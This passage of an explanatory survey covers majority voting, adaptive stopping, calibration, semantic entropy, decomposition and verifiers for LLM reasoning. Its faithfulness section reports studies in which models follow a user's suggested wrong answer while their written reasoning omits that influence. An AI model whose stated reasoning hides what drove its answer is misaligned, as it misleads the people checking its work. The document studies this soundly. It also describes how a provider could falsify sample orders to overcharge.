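|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 1,000 | 500 | 3,500 |
| Least-to-most, five sub-questions | 7,000 | 600 | 10,000 |
| Vote of 40, prompt processed once | 1,000 | 20,000 | 101,000 |
| Vote of 40, prompt processed every time | 40,000 | 20,000 | 140,000 |

Least-to-most prompting uses about three times as much compute as one chain here, and a tenth as much as the vote that uses less compute. Caching reduces its compute further if each prompt begins with the whole previous prompt. The five solving calls then contain about 1,400 tokens of new input instead of 6,000. Without caching, the compute used to reread earlier answers grows with the square of m, and beyond 21 sub-questions the repeated answers take up more tokens than the repeated prompt.

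Delay follows a different pattern. At 50 tokens per second, one chain takes 10 seconds. Forty chains take as long as the slowest of them if the hardware can run them all at once, and 400 seconds if it runs them one by one. Least-to-most prompting takes 12 seconds plus the overhead of six calls, and extra hardware doesn't help, because each sub-question needs the answers before it. Taking ten votes on every sub-question would raise the output of the solving calls to 5,000 tokens but add little delay, since those votes can run in parallel. (MAKER's cost formula shows why such votes are cheapest when the steps are short.)

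### What voting costs with reasoning models

Reasoning models write much longer chains, so each vote takes more compute. In an example from Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 68% to 82% with 511 extra chains per question, which used 100 million extra tokens in all. The test has 30 questions, so the model answered about four more correctly, at roughly 24 million extra tokens for each.

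The real figure may be higher than 100 million tokens, which works out to about 6,500 per chain. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) reports about 22,900 tokens per chain for the same model and questions. At that length, the 511 extra chains per question would take about 350 million tokens, although differences in settings could explain part of the gap.

### Stopping when the vote looks settled

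If the first ten samples all agree, another 30 will rarely change the result. Adaptive stopping ends sampling for a question once the answers so far seem to settle it. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced an early version, Adaptive-Consistency:

1. Software draws one sample and updates the vote count.
2. It takes the votes for the leading answer, v₁, and for the runner-up, v₂.
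3. It calculates the probability that the leader is truly the more common of the two, treating every possible split between them as equally likely before the first vote. This is the share of a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution that lies above one half.
4. It stops if that probability exceeds 0.95 or the budget runs out, and otherwise draws again.

Sampling stops when the vote reaches 4 to 0, 6 to 1 or 8 to 2. A lead of 9 to 1 gives a probability of 99.4%.

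Across 17 datasets and three models, the method used 3.3 times fewer samples on average, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. GPT-3.5 needed an average of 10.0 samples out of 40. The less accurate Vicuna-13B needed 21.7, probably because its answers disagreed more often.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Escape Sky-high Cost*, used a simpler rule. They drew samples in windows of five, or eight for MATH problems, and stopped when all the answers in a window matched. If no window matched, they took a vote over all 40 samples, or 64 for MATH. A 64-sample vote on the whole MATH test cost about $2,000 through GPT-4's API. The rule reduced GPT-4's average from 64 samples to 42.4 on MATH and from 40 to 8.0 on GSM8K, with no change in accuracy. Llama 2 7B, which solved under 8% of the MATH problems, still used an average of 62.5 samples out of 64.

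Much of the saving was possible only because the original votes were larger than necessary. On GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 89.07% with a fixed vote of about eight samples and 89.29% with 40. On MATH, a fixed vote of about 42 samples scored 59.98%, and one of 64 scored 60.32%. Choosing a smaller fixed vote would have saved as much compute and lowered accuracy by about a third of a percentage point at most.

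### Stopping sooner with the model's confidence

Counting votes gives low-confidence and high-confidence answers equal weight. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) uses a confidence score c for each sample, calculated for example from its token probabilities. For each candidate answer, the method multiplies together one number per sample, which is c if the sample gives that answer and (1 − c)/(K − 1) if it does not. K is the number of candidates, including one that stands for any answer not yet seen. The method divides each product by the sum of all the products and stops sampling when the largest share passes a threshold.

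Suppose the first sample answers 25 with confidence 0.9 and the second agrees with confidence 0.8. The products are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for 25 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for anything else, so 25 has a share of 97%. If the second sample had answered 40 with confidence 0.8, the share for 25 would be 67%, and sampling would probably continue.

With two 7-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks, CGES reduced the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 and stayed within 0.4 points of the full vote's accuracy. Adaptive-Consistency needed 8.6 calls in the same tests and was about as accurate. CGES did best on GSM8K, with 2.4 calls, and worst on GPQA Diamond, where confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers. On GPQA Diamond it used 12.4 calls, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 47.9%. These savings are compatible with Althoubi's finding that confidence weights rarely change the winner of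 a vote, because confidence in CGES mainly affects when sampling stops.

The savings are somewhat optimistic because Aghazadeh and colleagues chose the threshold for each benchmark after measuring accuracy, whereas a user has to set it beforehand. They reported the lowest threshold that came within 0.2 points of the full vote's accuracy, or the highest threshold tested if none did.

In *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) stopped after one answer if its confidence was high enough. Compared with a 16-sample vote, this reduced Gemma 3 4B's compute by 71% on GSM8K and 49% on MATH-500. On Omni-MATH, a harder set, it reduced Llama 3.2 3B's compute by 22%, and accuracy fell from 16.1% to 15.3%. All these rules save the most compute on easy questions, where voting also improves accuracy least.

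### What a statistical guarantee covers

*Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) points out that Adaptive-Consistency's threshold of 0.95 does not guarantee finding the modal answer at least 95% of the time. If a model gives one answer 51% of the time and another 49%, the first four samples all give the less common answer 5.8% of the time, and the method then stops. Every later check adds another chance to stop on that answer.

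Several rules from 2026 do come with a guarantee. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, estimate from similar past questions how concentrated a model's answers tend to be. Sampling stops once the leader is the modal answer with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk. With two options and a known probability p for the modal answer, this means waiting for a lead of

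ln((1 − δ)/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p)) votes, rounded up.

For a 5% risk, the required lead is three votes if p = 0.8 and eight if p = 0.6. With more than two options, software needs to track only the votes for the leader, the runner-up and everything else combined. This provably loses no speed as δ approaches zero. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimate from past questions.

*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) needs no such estimate and no list of the possible answers. The user names an answer before sampling starts, and the method certifies it as the modal answer once it is far enough ahead of the runner-up and more probable than any answer that has not yet appeared could be. The second condition matters because, at a 5% error level, the method's formula still allows an answer that has never appeared in 20 samples to have a probability of about 24%. The error limit holds however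 often the software checks the count.

This certainty can cancel the savings from stopping early. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) analyses a certified rule that cannot stop before 53 samples at a 5% risk, even if every sample agrees, so it never stops early with a budget of 20 samples. Questions need even more samples when the top two answers are close in probability. If those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3, applying the theoretical minimum for very small risks to a 5% risk gives roughly 420 samples.

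Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, reduce the number of samples by using the probability a model assigns to every option at the end of each chain. In one chain, Llama 3.2 3B assigned 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10 to options A to D, which is more informative than the letter B alone. On a multiple-choice test, their rule used 46–96% fewer samples than rules that use only the answers. Their theory also shows that the advantage disappears if the model assigns all the probability to one option at the end of every chain. Bahuguna found almost exactly that in Qwen2.5-7B's answers on GPQA Diamond, so the method may save little with models that write out their reasoning first.

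All these guarantees cover only which answer the model gives most often, not whether it is correct. On the fact-checking question where GPT-3.5 gave one wrong answer 56% of the time and the right one 34%, a sound rule would very probably certify the wrong answer. Ota and colleagues, who call their guarantee "distinct from answer correctness", suggest using it in emergency-room triage. A certificate there would show which urgency score the model gives a patient most often, and a doctor would still have to judge whether the score was right.

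### Fewer samples can take longer

An adaptive rule that checks after each answer must run its calls one at a time, whereas a fixed vote can run them all at once. Aghazadeh and colleagues reported that CGES reduced the time per AIME 2024 question from 136 seconds to 48, but they assumed that the model handled one request at a time. At that rate, each of the fixed vote's 16 calls takes about 8.5 seconds. With enough hardware to run all 16 at once, the vote would take little more than 8.5 seconds in total, several times faster than CGES. Li and colleagues compromised between the two approaches by drawing samples in small windows.

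Adaptive rules also let a provider that bills per chain overcharge. Qiu and colleagues show how a dishonest provider could add chains while appearing to follow its published rule. If the first four answers are all A, Adaptive-Consistency should stop. The provider could secretly draw a fifth, get B, and report the order as A, A, A, B, A. The rule then appears to require more samples, which the provider can charge for. Checking the list against the rule would not expose the fraud, because every reported answer is genuine.

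### Cutting chains short

Instead of drawing fewer chains, Fu and colleagues stop unpromising ones partway through. Their method, DeepConf, works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 complete chains for the question.
2. Software measures confidence along each chain by averaging over windows of 2,048 tokens, and records the lowest value. Confidence is high where the model strongly favours one next token.
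3. It sets a cut-off that only the most confident 10% of those chains would pass. A cautious version lets 90% pass.
4. The model writes further chains, and software ends any chain whose confidence drops below the cut-off.
5. Sampling stops when one answer holds 95% of the confidence-weighted vote, or after 512 chains.

The largest token saving was 84.7%, for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025. Token use fell from 323 million to 49 million, while accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. Across three models and four competitions, the strict version saved 44–85% of tokens and the cautious version saved 19–59%. The strict version lowered accuracy in three of the twelve comparisons, each time by less than one percentage point. It can fail when a model is confident in wrong answers, because the chains it keeps are then the wrong ones.

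These counts come from a stored pool of 4,096 finished chains per problem, so they show tokens saved rather than time. Even after the largest saving, GPT-OSS-120B used nearly 80 times as many tokens as it did with one chain per question. One chain scored 91.8%, and the extra tokens produced about two more correct answers on 30 questions.

Al-Khalili and colleagues save tokens by having the chains share a beginning. The model writes up to 2,048 tokens once, software finds the point where the model's confidence was lowest, and 32 continuations branch from there. This used 3–30% fewer tokens and up to 57% less time than 32 separate chains. Accuracy was mostly similar, but one model's score fell from 66.9% to 62.1% on GPQA Diamond. If the model misreads the question in the shared beginning, all 32 continuations start from that mistake.

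### A written solution and a program

Two samples that reason in the same way may make the same mistake. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) therefore alternate between a written chain of thought and a short program that computes the answer. In the fastest version, sampling stops as soon as a written answer matches a programmed one, or when Adaptive-Consistency's rule would stop it. Mistakes in the two formats seldom lead to the same number. For example, a written solution might get 53 − 35 wrong, which a program would not, while a program might divide where it should take a remainder.

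Over five models and five sets of mostly numerical questions, this method used an average of 4.3 samples instead of 40 (9.3 times fewer) and 9.8 times fewer tokens. Two samples were enough for 78.6% of questions. Accuracy was 85.4%, slightly better than the 84.6% for a vote among 40 written solutions. Running the programs added about 0.9 seconds per question. On the same questions, Adaptive-Consistency used 5.6 times fewer samples than the full vote, and the window rule used 4.4 times fewer.

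Saparkhan and colleagues found that matching answers were "safe" at least 99% of the time, but they count an answer as safe if it is correct or if the full vote would also have been wrong. The figure therefore measures how little accuracy is lost by stopping on a match, not how often matching answers are correct. When both solutions were wrong, they usually shared a misreading, such as treating a recurring pay rise as a one-time rise. The method also needs a model that can program. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, even after extra training in both kinds of solution, the fastest version scored 49.8%, below the 51.4% for a vote among written solutions only.

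### Choosing when to vote at all

Skipping the vote saves the most compute. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (November 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues compared one greedy answer with a vote among five sampled answers for two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma 3 1B, each at full and reduced numerical precision. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the vote corrected a wrong greedy answer on 4–12.5% of questions and replaced a right one with a wrong one on 3–10.5%.

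They then calculated the compute and accuracy of a perfect selection rule, which would use the vote only on questions where it corrected the greedy answer. If a share p of questions needs a vote among N answers, and the greedy answer counts as one of them, the rule generates an average of 1 + (N − 1)p answers per question. With N = 5 and p = 12.5%, that is 1.5 answers instead of 5, or 30% of the compute. Across all the tests, the perfect rule used 23–30% of the compute of always voting and reached 109–174% of its accuracy.

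Researchers call such a perfect chooser an oracle, and nobody can run one, because it has to know which answers are correct. It also benefits from luck. If two independent attempts at a question each have a 40% chance of being right, an oracle that picks a right attempt when there is one succeeds 64% of the time, even though a user could not have told from the attempts which to choose. The oracle also beats always voting whenever voting replaces even one correct answer with a wrong one, so it was almost certain to win all 12 comparisons, and its score is best read as an upper limit.

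Yang and colleagues also built a chooser that can run in practice, using the model's confidence in its greedy answer and, in most cases, simple features of the question. It used 36–79% less compute than always voting and kept about 98% of the accuracy. The accuracy figure is uncertain, with the lower ends of its confidence intervals between 76% and 86%, and the researchers tuned the chooser on the same questions they used to score it. Never voting is sometimes nearly as good. For full-precision Qwen, it would have kept 95% of the accuracy with a fifth of the compute.

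The results cover only very small models and five votes per question. Between 80% and 90% of the spoiled answers lost to an answer that had at most two of the five votes, so taking more votes might have corrected some of them.

### Comparing like with like

A fair test gives each method the same number of tokens, including those spent on warm-up samples, abandoned chains and calls used only for planning or choosing. It also reports the delay, because the method that does best with equal tokens may not be the fastest. In Althoubi's tests, one long answer from Qwen3-8B was more accurate than a vote of eight short ones and used fewer tokens. But if the eight were generated in parallel, the long answer would take more than four times as long.

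The comparison should also include a better model. Al-Khalili and colleagues report results for two models of equal size, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-8B. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-8B from the same base model as Qwen3-8B, using outputs from its larger R1 model. The table shows accuracy and total tokens for each test.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, one chain | Qwen3-8B, vote of 32 | DeepSeek-8B, one chain |
|---|---|---|---|
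| AIME 2024 | 68.7%, 0.6 million | 80.1%, 20.2 million | 80.0%, 0.7 million |
| AIME 2025 | 64.0%, 0.7 million | 75.4%, 22.0 million | 75.3%, 0.8 million |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.2%, 2.6 million | 62.1%, 83.3 million | 60.8%, 2.5 million |

Switching models gave nearly the same accuracy as 32 votes, with about a thirtieth of the tokens. Voting over 32 chains still helped after the switch, raising DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 75.3% to 83.3%, but it used 25.2 million tokens.

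## Does agreement between samples mean the answer is right?

The share of samples that agree on an answer can be used as a confidence score for that answer. If 36 of 40 samples agree, for example, the score would be read as a 90% chance that the answer is right. Researchers judge such scores by calibration and discrimination, and a score can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Calibration and discrimination

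A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, about 90% of the answers that score 90% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups answers with similar scores and averages the gap between each group's average score and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated score has an error of zero.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have the higher scores.

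Suppose three right answers score 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones score 70% and 50%. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The scores average 70%, which is ten points too high because only 60% of the answers are right. Subtracting ten points from each score would correct the average without changing the AUROC, because the order stays the same. Giving all five answers a score of 60% would also correct the average, but the AUROC would fall to 0.5 and the scores would be useless for choosing which answers to check.

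### Where agreement does well

In the first tests of self-consistency, accuracy on GSM8K rose with agreement. Althoubi tested newer models, using AUROC to measure how well agreement among eight samples separated right answers from wrong ones. For the two Qwen3 models, with trained reasoning on or off, AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 on MATH-500 and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the other four benchmarks. It was slightly lower with reasoning on, though not on every benchmark, which fits the finding that wrong answers match more often in that mode.

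Multiple-choice questions limit how well any score can do, because a lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. If a is its accuracy and c is the chance that a guess is right, then K = (a − c)/(1 − c). The best possible score would rank every known answer above every wrong one, but would rank a lucky guess above a wrong answer only half the time. Known answers make up K/a of the right answers and lucky guesses make up (1 − K)c/a, so the highest possible AUROC is

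K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a.

Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of GPQA Diamond questions right, so K is about 18% and the highest possible AUROC is 0.735. Agreement between its samples had an AUROC of 0.605, which is poor, but less poor when compared with 0.735 than with 1.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended the idea to free text, using the grouping by meaning that Kuhn and colleagues had developed:

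1. The model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. Software groups the answers by meaning.
3. Software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get P(c), and calculates the semantic entropy, −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they spread over more meanings. In the earlier example of France's capital, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 if "Paris" and "It's Paris" count separately and 0.33 if they count as one answer. When a company does not disclose token probabilities, the share of samples in each group can replace P(c) and works about as well.

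Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another sample may well differ. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might give the correct answer, KRAS G12C, on one run and KRAS G12D on the next.

Across six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for a model's estimated probability that its own answer was true. This means that in about 79% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer had the higher semantic entropy. High semantic entropy is a useful warning, but it misses many errors, and all the models tested are now old.

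The grouping can also cause false alarms. When some samples gave a television service's launch date as 1998 and others gave it as 1 October 1998, the software counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer. For longer texts, the researchers split each passage into separate claims, used a model to write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions.

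Entropy can also distinguish votes with the same agreement rate. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (2025) compares two cases with ten possible answers. In one, the top two answers have 50% and 49% of the votes. In the other, the top answer has 50% and the other nine share the rest equally. Entropy is about 0.76 in the first case and 1.79 in the second, so the first looks more certain by this measure. The lead over the runner-up suggests the opposite, since it is one percentage point in the first case and 44 in the second. The lead is the better measure for judging whether a larger vote would have the same winner.

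### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy cannot detect an error that every sample repeats. Althoubi summarises an experiment in which Tan and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen samples per question and picked out the questions on which every sample gave the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 for these errors, compared with 0.88 for errors on which the samples differed.

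The low figure follows largely from how the researchers chose the errors. If all the samples mean the same thing, their semantic entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. No right answer can then look more certain than the wrong ones, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. Larger models made such errors at least as often as smaller ones, which is more informative because it means a user cannot count on a bigger model to make them rare.

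### How often high agreement is wrong

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how closely agreement between samples tracks correctness on hard questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course ran three OpenAI models on GPQA Diamond and AIME, with 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was always positive but never strong. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The table gives results for GPQA Diamond, where "high agreement" means that at least 80% of the samples matched.

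| Model | Majority answer correct | Questions with high agreement | Wrong despite high agreement | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 59% | 39% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.41 |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, had the most agreement between its samples but was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. When at least 80% of its samples matched, their answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval 40–56%). Judging from the table, it was right about a third of the time on the remaining questions, so high agreement raised the chance of a right answer only to about half. For GPT-4.1 mini with chain-of-thought prompting, that chance rose from just under 40% to 72%.

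GPT-4.1's prompts did not ask for a chain of thought, so the 48% figure is strong evidence against trusting repeated direct answers, but weaker evidence about voting over full reasoning paths. None of the three was a reasoning model.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping once the samples agreed cut the number of samples by 60% without increasing errors. Agreement worked badly for deciding which model to use. When a smaller model's samples disagreed, Ding passed the question to a larger one, ending with GPT-4.1. The best version of this scheme got 36% of the questions right, while GPT-4.1 mini got 40% right when it answered all of them.

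On 50 GPQA questions, agreement between samples had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the model's own rating of its confidence from 0 to 100 and 0.19 for the probability it gave to its answer being true. The sample is too small to separate the three, but none was good enough to use alone. Bahuguna similarly found no signal that showed when to vote.

### Agreement on a letter

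The earlier example, in which a vote's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the answer options were shuffled, comes from Ding's test of GPT-4.1 mini. The test used 48 GPQA questions, with equal numbers of correct answers at A, B, C and D, and put the options in two new random orders. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell less, from 46% to 39%. The confidence intervals overlap even for the larger fall, so some of it could be chance.

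The effect on individual answers was clearer. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every option order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models also chose D about 15% of the time, regardless of which option was there, compared with 25% for an even spread. Reshuffling the options before each sample and counting votes by content would stop a preference for a letter from counting as agreement.

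### How far to trust the 48%

The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, so their results were not fully independent. Nobody recorded which model versions they used or when. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known model versions and 20 samples each. Both models were right 48% of the time, but GPT-4.1's samples again showed high agreement more often, on 81% of questions compared with 63% for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1's calibration was also worse, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

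On 28% of the benchmark's questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran them. These repeated errors could come from a misconception in the model, but Ding found that some questions seemed ambiguous or had the wrong answer in the key. A model that consistently gives the right answer to a mislabelled question would count as confidently wrong.

An exploratory test of three of Anthropic's Claude models, with ten samples per question, gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 had high agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. Opus got 58% of all the questions right, while leading models score above 90% on the full benchmark. The set-up probably held the models back, so these error rates are a poor guide to their normal performance.

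Models from different companies also tended to make the same mistakes, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), compared with the 38% expected from how often each model chose each letter. GPT-4.1 and the three Claude models all missed the same six of the 46 questions they shared. On one of these, the answer key listed B but all four models chose D, which could be a shared mistake or an error in the key.

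### When a direct answer and a decomposed answer disagree

Repeated samples all answer the same prompt, so anything misleading in it affects all of them. A different test is to ask the question directly, ask it again as a series of sub-questions, and compare the two answers. For example, a model asked directly which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital might answer Denmark, which joined later. It is less likely to make this mistake if the first sub-question only asks it to list the founding members.

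*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* tested this on nine models and 1,433 questions that each combine several facts. The models had no access to a search engine. Each answered under three conditions:

- Direct: the model received only the question.
- Assistive: the model also received a full list of sub-questions and answered them all in one response.
- Incremental: the model answered each sub-question in a separate call, with earlier answers filled in but without the original question.

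The researchers checked every list of sub-questions by hand, so a bad list could not explain a wrong answer. Decomposition usually made the six open models more accurate, in one case by 29 points. It helped the three strongest models little. The change for GPT-5.1 ranged from a gain of 3.2 points to a loss of 7.8, depending on the question set and condition.

Disagreement was still useful for GPT-5.1. The researchers replaced the direct answer with "I don't know" whenever the decomposed answer differed. Because disagreement is a yes-or-no flag, its AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it does not flag. For three of the models, the table compares the range of AUROC across the six question sets for disagreement and for asking the model whether it was sure of its answer.

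| Model | Asking "are you sure?" | Direct and assistive answers differ | Direct and incremental answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.61–0.74 | 0.65–0.81 | 0.65–0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62–0.69 | 0.71–0.91 | 0.71–0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64–0.71 | 0.65–0.82 | 0.65–0.80 |

The best result was for Llama 3.3 70B on Bamboogle, where disagreement flagged 90% of the wrong answers and about 8% of the right ones. Asking the model whether it was sure caught only 37% of the wrong answers. When ordinary self-consistency was used as a warning, the answers it flagged were usually wrong, but it missed most of the errors.

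A disagreement between answers does not show which one to use. When the direct and assistive answers of the strongest models differed, both were wrong in 67% of the cases the researchers examined. The model probably lacked a fact in those cases, so declining to answer was more sensible than switching to the decomposed answer.

The test also misses errors that remain when the question is broken into sub-questions. On one dataset, CRAG, GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways, and asking it whether it was sure worked better than comparing answers. Abstaining when either test indicated a possible error worked better than using one test alone. The assistive comparison used 5.6 times as many tokens as a single direct answer, compared with 6.5 times for eight-sample voting. Both the accuracy gains and the warning depended on checked sub-questions, which a user with a new question would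 not have. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote usable sub-questions in most of the cases the researchers checked.

### Can the written reasoning be trusted?

If agreement is weak evidence, a user might read the reasoning instead. This helps only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. Faithfulness is separate from correctness, because a model can faithfully report a bad argument or give a sound argument that had no influence on its answer.

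Nobody can directly observe all of a model's reasoning, so researchers test for signs of unfaithfulness. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used an early Claude model and 1,200 multiple-choice questions to compare ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In the first, the model wrote and answered its sub-questions in one pass. In the second, called factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a separate call that did not include the original question, and a final call combined the answers.

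In one test, researchers planted a mistake in a reasoning step, had the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, it may not have depended on the written reasoning. In another test, researchers added a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer. The model never mentioned this remark in the reasoning they examined, so if it followed the suggestion, its reasoning left out part of what led to its answer.

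| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one pass | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering the sub-questions in separate calls looked the most faithful on both tests, but accuracy was about four points lower. The loss after a wrong suggestion was smaller because the calls that answered the sub-questions didn't include the suggestion. The final call did include it, which may be why some of the effect remained. Writing the sub-questions in one pass gave mixed results and made the model more likely to follow the suggestion than it was with an ordinary chain.

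The planted-mistake test is harder to interpret. A model that notices the mistake and corrects it in the next step will reach its original answer, and the test will count its written reasoning as ignored. Relying heavily on written steps also makes a real mistake in one of them more likely to change the answer. These results come from one long-outdated model, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct record of its reasoning to compare with.

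Least-to-most prompts that keep the original problem in later calls do not give the same protection from a misleading remark. Removing the problem from those calls would give that protection, but it would also cause the loss of accuracy that Bu and colleagues measured.

Voting does not test faithfulness, because it counts only the final answers. The chains of reasoning behind the winning answer may give different and even incompatible reasons, so voting does not produce a single explanation for it. Showing the user one chain would not explain why the others reached the same answer.

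Varied arguments for one answer can also make it look better supported than it is. Suppose a user remarks that the answer is probably B, and the remark sways the model. Forty samples could then give forty different arguments for B without mentioning the remark. The agreement rate would be 100%, and the chains would look like independent support to a reader who compared them.

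## Can voting or decomposition replace checking in technical work?

Voting cannot replace checking, because a vote only shows which answer a model gives most often. Decomposition can't replace it either, but it can make an answer easier for a person to check. How much this matters depends on what other ways each field has to test an answer.

| Field | What can test an answer | What the test can miss |
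|---|---|---|
| Software | Unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs | Faults on inputs nobody chose |
| Mathematics | A proof checker | A theorem that does not say what its author meant |
| Clinical, engineering and scientific judgement | Often nothing quick, only expert review, an experiment or the eventual outcome | Mistakes the expert shares, and harm done before the outcome is known |

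### Sampling with a verifier

A user with a verifier can sample many answers and keep one that passes, so a correct answer needs to appear only once and does not have to win a vote.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested an open DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults whose fixes can be checked with unit tests. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, at least one attempt passed the tests for 56% of the faults. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

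The team also sampled answers to MATH problems from Llama 3 8B, without a verifier. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. Majority voting and two methods based on a scoring model gained at most about one point, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

The 56% figure depends on the user already having good tests, because the same tests identified a successful fix and graded it. A programmer with a newly reported bug often has to write the test first.

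Proof checkers now support much harder work. In *Lean*, a 2026 talk about the proof checker and programming language of that name, Leo de Moura described how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. In a later talk, de Moura described how Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon used a Lean proof written by ChatGPT to resolve a $1,000 prize problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The validity of such a proof doesn't depend on how many other attempts failed or whether any two agreed.

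### What a test or a proof can miss

Suppose a share p of a model's programs is correct and passes the tests, and a share f of the wrong programs passes too. The chance that a passing program is correct is then

p / (p + f(1 − p)).

If 1% of wrong programs pass the test, a passing program is correct 99% of the time when 50% of the model's programs are correct, but only about half the time when 1% are. Sampling more programs does not change this. A weak model therefore needs a stricter test than a strong one.

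Tests can also reject correct code. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky tests, which could give different results for the same program. In another set, CodeContests, programs listed as correct failed the tests on 35 of 122 problems. Some of those problems allowed several correct outputs, but the tests accepted only one. With flaky tests, repeated sampling gives faulty programs more chances to pass by luck.

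A proof covers every input, but Lean checks only the theorem as written. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of stating the wrong theorem "specification risk". For example, a specification for a compression program might require only that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged satisfies this requirement but compresses nothing. Someone still has to read the specification and decide whether it covers everything that matters.

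### Five voting rules without a verifier

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether some form of voting could take the place of a verifier. They used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and four sets of two-option questions:

- 100 factual questions from BoolQ
- 100 questions from Com2Sense about whether an everyday scenario makes sense
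- 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended
- 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam

For each question and prompt type, every model gave 25 answers at a temperature of 0.7 and 25 at 1.0. The researchers compared five ways of choosing an answer, including a majority vote and taking the single answer with the highest stated confidence. Two others weighted each vote, one by stated confidence and the other by how popular the model expected the answer to be.

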